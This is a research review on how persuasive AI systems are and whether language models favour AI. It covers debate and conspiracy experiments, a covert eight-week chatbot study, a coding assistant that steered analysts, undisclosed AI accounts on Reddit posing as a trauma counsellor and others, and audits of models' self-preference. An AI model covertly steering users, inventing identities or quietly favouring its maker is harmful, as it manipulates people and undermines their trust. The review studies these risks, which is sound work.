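A few months earlier, the best summary of the research had found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average gap between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely people's answers vary, and expressing the gap this way makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales.

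That average covered very different experiments, and about three-quarters of the variation in the results reflected real differences between studies. Experiments with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models several generations old, accounted for 40% of the participants. For 44% of participants, the AI wrote a single text and held no conversation, so it couldn't use the speed that helped AI persuade people in later experiments. The meta-analysis mostly measured weaker models, often in a weaker format, so its results are compatible with those of 2026.

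Two large studies in 2025 found that conversations with AI can change people's political views. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*) reported shifts in voters' preferences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 moved it 52% more. The study's figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A chatbot's list of careers resembles a short message more than a debate, so the 7-point figure may be the better guide to such answers. However, the messages in the experiment were meant to persuade, and a career list usually isn't.

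The *Science* study also tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training, thought to be the same size, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers then built a scoring model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change someone's mind the most. This method, which a group with little money could also use, raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating one version of GPT-4o.

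Tailoring the argument to the individual, by contrast, added less than half a point on average. Kokotajlo's argument about persuasion tools is therefore only partly supported. Learning from many conversations helps, as the results with the scoring model show, but knowing the type of person has made little difference so far.

### Arguing for falsehoods, and what people repeat

Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so these experiments can't show whether AI persuades better when it is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, as instructed, and was allowed to lie in the first two experiments. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the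 theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and was nearly as effective. Very large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth, though. When the version without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

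In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. This had almost no effect on how well it argued against conspiracy theories, but it reduced the average gain in belief when the model argued for them to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory. It often argued against the theory instead, so these participants believed it less than before. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its previous effect. It persuaded people with true but misleading statements, for example by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the context.

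An instruction to be accurate should therefore work against pro-AI persuasion that relies on invented claims about AI, but would do little about persuasion that relies on a slanted selection of true ones.

The fourth experiment is relevant to whether people would spread the theories to others. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Of the four newer models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs substantially in both directions, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them.

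What people said they would share changed differently from what they believed. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion willing to promote it rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, and with Gemini it did not clearly change. In the formula for R, these models raised the proportion of people persuaded (p) without adding many who would pass the message on.

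Arguments for AI might not fizzle out in the same way. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that could be false because doing so can damage their reputation. In most company, people can say that AI is a good career without risking the ridicule they might face for claiming that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. If fear of embarrassment is what holds people back, praise for AI could spread about as easily as the corrections, at least among people who don't already dislike it. However, the experiment measured only intentions to share, not actual posting.

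### Facts or stories?

Several accounts of self-propagating persuasion, including the cocoon essay and Kulveit's, treat stories as the main means of persuasion, but the conversation experiments suggest that factual claims, accurate or not, are the greater danger.

The clearest comparison is in the *Science* study, which randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, "deep canvassing" (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences) and giving information. The information instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. No other instruction, including storytelling, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than it. Models and instructions that produced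 more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

Each additional claim probably persuades less than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, the 25 extra claims that the unconstrained AI made in the 2026 rematch would have added 7.5 points, but it beat the slowed-down version by only 4.2. Besides limiting the facts the AI supplied, the slowdown made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, although their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell further. Every model in the 2026 experiments on opinion was told to rely on information, so those experiments can't show that a model that told stories would have persuaded less.

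Responses with more information also contained more errors. When one version of GPT-4o followed the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to be why it was persuasive, because instructing a Llama model to make up facts didn't make it more convincing. People probably can't check dozens of claims during a live conversation, so false claims persuade them about as well as true ones.

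Facts may also matter less for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which measured opinions as well as behaviour such as signing real petitions and giving to charity. AI had sizeable effects on both, but its effects on opinion did not predict its effects on behaviour. Information changed opinions, but there was no sign that it drove the behaviour. This makes it harder to infer people's decisions about AI from changes in their beliefs. Stories or personal attachment could still matter when people buy, vote or protest.

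Direct tests of AI-written stories are few and small. The meta-analysis includes one, *Can AI Tell Good Stories?*, in which 734 people took part in two experiments with short health stories by GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues cite it as an example of AI failing to outperform human writers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a use closer to everyday life, in which a model explained an AI system's predictions through narratives. The narratives made people rely somewhat more on the predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate overall than with the predictions alone.

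A story that someone lives with for months, such as a long relationship with a chatbot that seems to have a personality, could still be persuasive. Telling a chatbot to use stories in a nine-minute conversation about politics is a poor test of that. But anyone who watches only for emotional or quasi-religious appeals would miss the method that has changed opinions most so far, which is to give a long, confident answer full of figures.

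### When the subject is AI

No known experiment has measured how much people's opinions change when a model is told to argue for AI investment, AI rights or looser AI regulation. One may exist, since new studies appear every month, but the main persuasion experiments were about other issues.

The closest experiment to self-propagating persuasion is *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which people discussed policy proposals with one of six models. Six of the twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots. It tested whether the discussions changed minds in the same way as organised public deliberation. The chatbots acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to win people over. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) instead studies briefing papers that describe AI systems in more or less human terms. It also checks whether readers start using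 that language themselves, which would be a small form of onward spread.

The general results give reasons to expect AI to be both more and less persuasive about AI than about other subjects. In the debater experiments, AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), and few people know much about data-centre subsidies or the legal status of AI systems. But readers may be more suspicious of a chatbot that praises AI, because it seems to have something to gain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, though such a label reveals only who wrote the message.

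The conspiracy experiments measured one attitude to AI, trust in generative AI. In the first experiment, participants' trust rose after the conversation whichever side the model took, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when it argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it argued against. A pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, found that the model left a better impression when it argued against the theories. There was no control group, so perhaps any interesting chat with an AI would raise trust as much.

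People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. Together, the two findings suggest a small feedback loop in which persuasion builds trust and trust makes later persuasion easier, even if the conversation is about another subject. But frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people, which counts against this. Familiarity may make people more cautious, or people who are hard to persuade may use AI more.

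### What a single paid session cannot show

These effects fade, and most were measured from ratings that people gave minutes after the conversation. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five after the others. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effects had also faded. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but its result fits the *Science* study's. At this rate, little of the effect of a conversation in January would remain by an election in November.

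The sessions also had an attentive audience. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour to read and reply, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes discussing the state pension age. There is some evidence that money wasn't their only motive. In the *Science* study, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven. Even so, they had signed up for a study, and it is harder to get people to start a conversation than to persuade them once they have agreed to one.

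Nobody in these sessions argued for the other side. In public life, hostile newspapers, sceptical friends and, increasingly, other chatbots challenge claims about AI. The conspiracy experiments suggest that such challenges matter a great deal. When a second conversation corrected the first model's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But unlike most corrections, this one came immediately and from a source they were already listening to.

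Finally, one conversation is a poor model of daily chatbot use. A second or third conversation might strengthen an effect before it fades, turning a shift of 2 points into a lasting shift of 10. Or it might add nothing, because the person has already heard the arguments or is tired of them. The experiments so far don't show which is true, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a topic for future research.

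## Does that power carry over to everyday life?

Very little of that power seems to carry over to political opinions. When a chatbot covertly argued with its users for eight weeks, their opinions barely changed, and campaigns that used AI in the 2026 United States midterm elections have seen few results from it. AI systems are much more persuasive when someone has asked them for help with a choice.

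### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of everyday persuasion. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that Kalla had built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy. Participants were not told this, and the chatbot argued only when the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

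Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a binary question about the policy, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla had no obvious reason to expect such a small effect, since he also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. He explains the difference by saying that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Outside an experiment, users choose the topic and can change it or close the window whenever they like.

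An average effect of 0.034 SD could have arisen in two ways. Perhaps the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation, but only about 9% of the group (0.034 ÷ 0.36) encountered them. Or perhaps most people encountered them, but a few sentences slipped into a chat about something else had hardly any effect. The difference matters for the loop because a developer could fix the first problem by making the chatbot bring up the topic more often, at a greater risk that users would notice, but this wouldn't fix the second.

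The comparison also slightly favours the open conversation. The conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of covert arguments from the first few weeks.

One percentage point could still matter for a product with a huge audience. Among 50 million voters, it would change 500,000 answers. But if the three groups were of similar size, each had only about a thousand people, which makes it hard to distinguish an effect of 0.034 SD from zero. Multiplying that effect by the number of chatbot users in a country would give a large number supported by very little evidence.

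### When people ask for help

Kalla's chatbot argued against opinions people already held, on a subject they might never have raised. A student who asks a chatbot what to do after university chose the subject and may have no firm view. Two experiments that resemble the student's situation found much larger effects.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to browse a real catalogue and choose one book to receive. The conditions ranged from traditional, clearly labelled advertising to a chatbot told to promote certain books without the reader noticing. Chatbot persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and few of them realised the chatbot had steered them. The stakes were low, since participants could swap their book for one dollar.

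In the second experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task to do with its coding assistant, Claude Code, according to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA in *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"). The analysts had to evaluate an advice programme for an invented farming cooperative and make four decisions about method. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the assistant would favour. The assistant had to argue honestly and give way if the evidence pointed to the other option.

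The analysts chose the option that their assistant favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so the figure would have been about 50% if the assistant had no influence. Analysts who had already formed a view changed it 60% of the time when the assistant disagreed, but only 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the assistant's arguments in at least one of their written answers, sometimes word for word, but only 15% acknowledged borrowing them. About half considered the final recommendation mostly their own.

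The assistant had less influence on the last question, whether to extend the programme to all the farms. Of the analysts whose assistant recommended extending it, 54% were in favour, compared with 36% of those whose assistant advised against it. By then the analysts had their own results and a threshold to compare them with. Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately given the assistants strong preferences, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller.

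These findings are compatible with Kalla's. People who want help with a task read the advice closely and have to make a decision soon, while few people chatting about economic policy have an immediate decision to make. Many questions about AI are requests for help, such as which software an office should buy or whether to retrain as a programmer. Questions about AI regulation are more like Kalla's questions about economic policy. If the same pattern holds for questions about AI, persuasion by AI systems would affect careers and purchases sooner than votes, and the loop would depend more on customers' money than on political support.

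### What eight weeks can't show

Kalla measured views on a policy, and attachment to a chatbot may develop differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Different groups discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Before the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Emotional support from the chatbot shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to promote itself, so daily use might change how people feel about AI even if covert argument doesn't change their politics.

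Kalla also changed only one chatbot, so his participants could still hear the other side elsewhere, including from other AI systems. If every popular assistant leaned the same way, people might hear much less of the other side. Anthropic's researchers raise a similar concern that separate research teams may reach conclusions that look independent even though models with the same preferences shaped them all. An experiment like Kalla's would miss a shared influence of this kind, because it would affect the comparison group too.

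Eight weeks is also too short to show the effects of using an assistant from school to retirement. Opinions might shift slightly each year until the total change is large, or people might learn to discount what their assistant says on certain subjects.

### Little sign of it in elections

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects would be visible by now. He looks for them in the midterms and in covert foreign operations and finds none.

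Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures cited in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans. One advertisement attacked Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed by showing left-wing politicians in Greek armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse to take over Michigan. El-Sayed won, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

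Tadepalli also points out that the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had produced a late swing to the Republicans, the party should have done better than the polls predicted.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Republicans faced widespread discontent and might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, so the late swing that Tadepalli looks for could have happened but been hidden by a larger polling error in the other direction. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought that many of the advertisements failed because they were absurd. They also used AI mainly to produce pictures, and viewers couldn't ask questions or object, so we can learn little from them about a system that can hold a conversation.

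AI-powered text messages are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns whose AI agents texted voters and discussed politics with anyone who replied. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said its more than 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about 1.7 per 100.

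Even very persuasive conversations have little effect on average opinion when so few people reply. If each of Vector's texts went to a different voter, and each conversation moved opinion by 10 points, about as much as in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift among everyone who received a text would be about 0.12 points. Doubling either the agent's persuasiveness or the number of people who reply would raise this to 0.23.

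A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the voters who replied kept talking for at least an hour, which would be 3,500 to 7,000 people. (Tadepalli attributes this figure to the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, but it comes from Vector.) The partner also described a woman who told the agent about her parents' racism, which she said she had never discussed with anyone. Vector sells this service, so it has an incentive to share its best stories. Still, these accounts suggest that the main difficulty is getting a reply.

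Parsi's campaign also shows that AI persuasion doesn't have to favour AI. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres built without local people's consent. His campaign still used a chatbot because he thought it would help voters feel heard.

Even when AI makes persuasion cheaper, campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a real saving, but much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

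Covert operations have had the same difficulty. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying. Before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, which would directly benefit part of the AI industry. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, but gives no measurement.

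These are only the operations that somebody caught. A successful one might be better hidden, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may come to light much later or never. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher, pointed out that small operations with limited reach can have more impact if influencers or politicians share their material.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

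The best-known evidence against Tadepalli is an experiment that caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers didn't disclose to users that the accounts were AI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of the forum's users.

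In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile of forum users. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do. But the two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors rated the quality of arguments, while the forum's users reported whether they had changed their minds.

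The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, adds that the experiment profiled users by demographic characteristics without their consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers withdrew their paper, so the 98% figure never passed peer review.

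Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI system that wanted to do harm would lie too. That is a fair point about fake accounts, but it applies less to a mainstream assistant, whose users know it is a machine and wouldn't believe it if it claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the invented identities.

The Zurich experiment took place outside the laboratory, but it didn't face the problem that made the text messages fail. People go to r/ChangeMyView to read arguments against their own opinions, so the Zurich accounts had an attentive audience that had asked to be persuaded, much like the participants in a paid study.

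### Good at arguing, poor at getting a hearing

Linch's overall estimate is much lower than the Reddit result suggests. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, lying and inventing new ideologies, and places AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making a sale. Linch holds this view with "moderate uncertainty" and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world than to the few experiments. The estimate appeared a month before the midterms. Kalla's experiment and the election have since added some support, although the election adds less than Tadepalli thinks.

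The estimate is compatible with the finding that AI out-argues champion debaters, because the two measure different abilities. A good salesperson can get a stranger to stop and listen, which none of the debate experiments required. An AI could be better than any human at persuading people once a conversation has started and still be worse than most salespeople at starting one. Tadepalli makes the same distinction in an essay subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

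People who use a popular assistant start the conversation, choose to read its answers and come back the next day. Campaigns and foreign agencies have to pay for that kind of access and mostly fail to get it, so their failures are weak evidence of what an assistant could do with an audience it already has. Kalla's experiment is more relevant, and it suggests that access alone isn't enough if the topic seldom comes up or people already have a view.

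Companies can also choose not to use this access. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a test of what ChatGPT told people about the midterms. Princeton University researchers recruited users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through each person's own account. Before the election, when people described their priorities and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, when the question was whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616.

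The sources ChatGPT cited changed more abruptly. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. The researchers don't establish why, but the drop shows how quickly an assistant's answers can change for all its users.

Elections are an obviously sensitive subject, so companies have a reason to keep their assistants cautious about them. A question about a career in AI looks harmless by comparison, and the person asking wants a recommendation.

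## Do language models already speak in favour of AI?

When people ask what to study or build, language models usually favour AI. The most detailed audit available found that AI topped most of the models' lists of recommendations, and that models gave a job a higher salary if its title mentioned AI. The evidence on whether models favour their own makers is more mixed. Researchers know very little about what models say on AI policy, although slanted answers there could do more to loosen limits on AI than slanted career advice.

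### What models recommend

Trabelsi and colleagues, whose figure for career lists came up earlier, audited eleven models from nine companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 100 questions, such as "What are the top 5 job roles right now?", by listing five suggestions in order, without explanation.

AI appeared in 75.18% of the 1,100 lists. It usually came first when it appeared, with an average position of 1.23. It was in 99.27% of the lists about start-ups and 98.55% of those about what to study, but only 41.45% of those about investment, with career lists in between. The share of lists that included AI also varied by model, from 57% for IBM's Granite to 86% for Google's Gemma.

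Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would recommend AI. In 2026, it may be sensible to tell a student to learn about AI.

The study's questions and counting method also pushed the figures up. Ten of the 25 start-up questions were about software, where an answer would be expected to include AI. A list counted if a single item used a term such as "AI", so one suggestion of AI-powered bookkeeping was enough. Every question also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research in which this kind of wording made models recommend AI more often. Models might mention AI much less when asked, for example, what to do with a history degree.

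### The effect of a job title

To show that models overrate AI, the researchers needed questions with a right answer. They used the government pay records mentioned earlier, which come from applications for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 similar ones, gave the models each job's title, occupation, industry and location, and asked them to estimate the yearly salary.

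On average, the estimates were 11.03% too high for AI jobs and 3.51% too high for the others. All eleven models overestimated AI jobs by more, and the gap ranged from 4.59 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Matching can't rule out that the AI jobs differed from the others in some unmatched way, such as their city. The researchers therefore took 495 pairs of one AI job and one other job, and swapped the titles. For each pair, each model estimated four salaries, one for each combination of title and job details. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average. Only the title had changed, so it must have caused the increase.

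The recorded pay difference for these pairs was the 2.66% mentioned earlier. If a model estimated $100,000 for a job under its ordinary title, it would estimate about $110,170 under the AI title, whereas the recorded difference would imply about $102,660. The model's estimate for the AI title is 7.3% higher than that, which is the researchers' measure of how much the models exaggerate.

The title swap is the strongest test in the audit because it rules out every explanation based on the job's other details. But it changes the whole title, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI". "Machine learning engineer" may suggest someone more senior or specialised than "programmer", and a model might respond to that instead. Trabelsi and colleagues would have preferred titles that differed only in the mention of AI, but the records contained too few of them.

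The benchmark is a more serious problem. The models estimated salaries, but the researchers compared them with the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area, which is the minimum an employer must pay. If employers pay AI specialists further above the prevailing wage than other staff, the models exaggerate by less than 7.3%, or perhaps not at all. The prevailing wage also depends mainly on occupation, place and level of skill, and the researchers had matched the jobs on most of these, so we would expect the records to show only a small difference even if AI jobs paid much better in practice. An AI title still raises the models' estimates by about 10%, but it is less certain that 10% is too much.

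### Is it only AI, or anything high-tech?

To test whether models favour AI itself or overrate any fashionable technology, Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI only with closely related fields. They asked the models to predict how many degrees and certificates American colleges had awarded in particular programmes, given the previous year's number. Half of the 608 records were for AI programmes, and the rest were for fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the number of awards in AI programmes by 28.47% more than in the others.

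That percentage is less impressive when the numbers are small. In 209 of the 608 records, the programme had no graduates. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to both the prediction and the true number, so a model that predicted three graduates when there were none was counted as making a fourfold overestimate.

Many AI programmes are also new, and a model could fail to account for the fact that nobody has had time to graduate. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to 14.57%, and the lower end of its margin of error almost reached zero. The result also depended heavily on the year and the model. The gap was 54.49% in 2024 but 7.69% in 2023, and it ranged from 7.40% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 91.73% for Claude Sonnet 5.

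The models probably favour AI over the rest of computing, but by an uncertain amount. They also had no web search and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a chatbot that looks up salaries before it answers might be more accurate.

None of these experiments can show why the models lean towards AI. But the AI title raised estimates by similar amounts in models that companies sell (9.54%) and models that anyone can download (10.54%). This fits a cause that all the developers share, such as similar training text, better than a scheme by one company. It isn't conclusive, because all these developers benefit if people think well of AI.

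### Which model does a model prefer?

A chatbot that praises itself over a rival may affect which AI company earns the money, but not necessarily how much people spend on AI. Self-preference therefore matters less to the loop than a general pro-AI bias does, but it has led to one of the more revealing experiments on where a model's bias comes from.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a word game to test whether models favour themselves. Each model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of 16 words, half pleasant, like "love" and "joy", and half unpleasant, like "war" and "failure". It had to put one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would favour itself in about half of its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, when used through their public websites, favoured themselves in 87% to 98%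 of answers.

When the researchers repeated the game through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use, GPT-4o's preference disappeared. They suspected this was because the model could no longer identify itself. On the website, OpenAI's hidden instructions apparently begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API leaves this out. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

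So the researchers added one line telling the model its name, and in some tests they gave it a rival's name instead. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT.

| What GPT-4o knew about itself | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| **Public website, with OpenAI's instructions** | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| **API, with no name given** | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| **API, told that it was ChatGPT** | 91.2% | 94.3% |
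| **API, told that it was the rival** | 0.4% | 0.2% |

When told that it was a rival model, GPT-4o preferred that rival almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched to Claude when told that it was Claude, but when told that it was ChatGPT, it was roughly neutral between GPT and Gemini. The effect even appeared with Kingo, a model that the researchers had made up.

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 97.9% of its answers when it went by the name ChatGPT, but in only 10.0% when it was given a rival's name. The name had less influence on its preferences between chief executives. Even as ChatGPT, it preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

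A single line of text was enough to turn GPT-4o into a supporter of Google, which should not have happened if OpenAI had trained it to be loyal to OpenAI. The result also doesn't look like the behaviour of a system that wants its own product to survive, unless the line really fooled it. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from human writing that speakers usually think well of themselves, and so it speaks well of whichever character it is playing. Lehr and colleagues still see a risk that a more capable model, if it had goals of its own, might start out biased towards its own continued operation.

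Self-preference of this kind probably doesn't explain the pro-AI bias in Trabelsi and colleagues' audit. Their instructions never told a model its name or that it was an AI, and one set called it "a salary estimation assistant". If models favour themselves only when they know what they are, these instructions were unlikely to trigger self-preference. But the audit used newer models, which may know their identity without being told. A researcher could test this by telling a model that it is a human careers adviser and seeing whether its salary estimates for AI jobs fall.

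### From word games to real decisions

In a word game, the model must choose one name or the other and has no facts to go on, so even a slight preference can settle every answer. Lehr and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business decisions: hiring a marketing manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. Each case included one detail that linked the candidate or product to a particular model. The job candidate, for example, had praised one model and dismissed another.

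The models gave the higher rating to the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the differences were small. GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. This is a large effect in standard deviations (0.76), but only because the model's ratings barely varied. The biggest gap was for the medical chatbot. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it rated the safety of the Gemini version at 5.12 and the GPT version at 4.57. Differences of this size could decide between two similar products but would seldom put a bad product ahead of a good one.

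Two studies from 2026 used questions closer to those that users ask, and their results are more mixed. In *Value Leakage*, the user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The study changed the company's name and compared the answers. Claude models were more optimistic when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini models were slightly more pessimistic when it was Google.

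The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but didn't acknowledge that it had influenced their answer. Users might take this as a sign of honesty and trust the figure more, even though the model hasn't corrected it.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how models respond to news stories about controversies at their makers and at other companies. It scores each company from −1 to 1, where 1 means its models always respond favourably about it and unfavourably about its competitors, and 0 means they treat all companies alike. xAI, which makes Grok, scored 0.15. A user who asked Grok about one scandal would be unlikely to notice a bias of that size, but over millions of conversations it could improve xAI's reputation.

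### A preference for AI writing

*AI–AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reports that models also favour text written by AI systems. Other researchers have found that models rate their own writing more highly than that of other models. Quality explains only part of this. Lehr and colleagues point out that it need not be self-preference, because a model may rate a certain style highly and also write in that style.

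Whatever the reason, this preference could help AI spread without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and the model ranks applications in polished AI prose higher. Applicants then have a reason to pay for an AI writing assistant, even if they dislike AI. The same would apply to shopkeepers if AI shopping assistants were the main readers of their product descriptions. In the terms of the loop, model output would lead to decisions about AI without first changing beliefs. How much this matters depends on how often people let AI systems make such choices.

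### What models say about AGI and regulation

Career advice and product ratings affect the AI industry's revenue, while voters and officials decide how fast AI may develop and under what rules. Few studies have examined what models say about the pace of AI development or its regulation.

The best-known study is by Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*. Around New Year 2024, they gave seven models 39 survey questions about AGI, such as how exciting or trustworthy it is. Scores ran from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The models averaged 3.77, compared with 2.97 for three groups of people. GPT-4 was the most enthusiastic, at 4.12, while Google's Bard scored 3.32, not far above the neutral 3.

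The comparison with people is weak. It included only 337 people, most of them from Serbia, and two of the three groups came from university networks. At least some people answered a Serbian translation, while the models answered in English. But the third group came from an international community of futurists, who might be expected to like the idea of AGI, and even they averaged 3.09, which was less positive than any of the seven models.

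Some models were also inconsistent. The total score of Perplexity's model varied by 16 points out of a possible 195 over three days. This is about 0.4 points per question, or half the gap between the models and the people.

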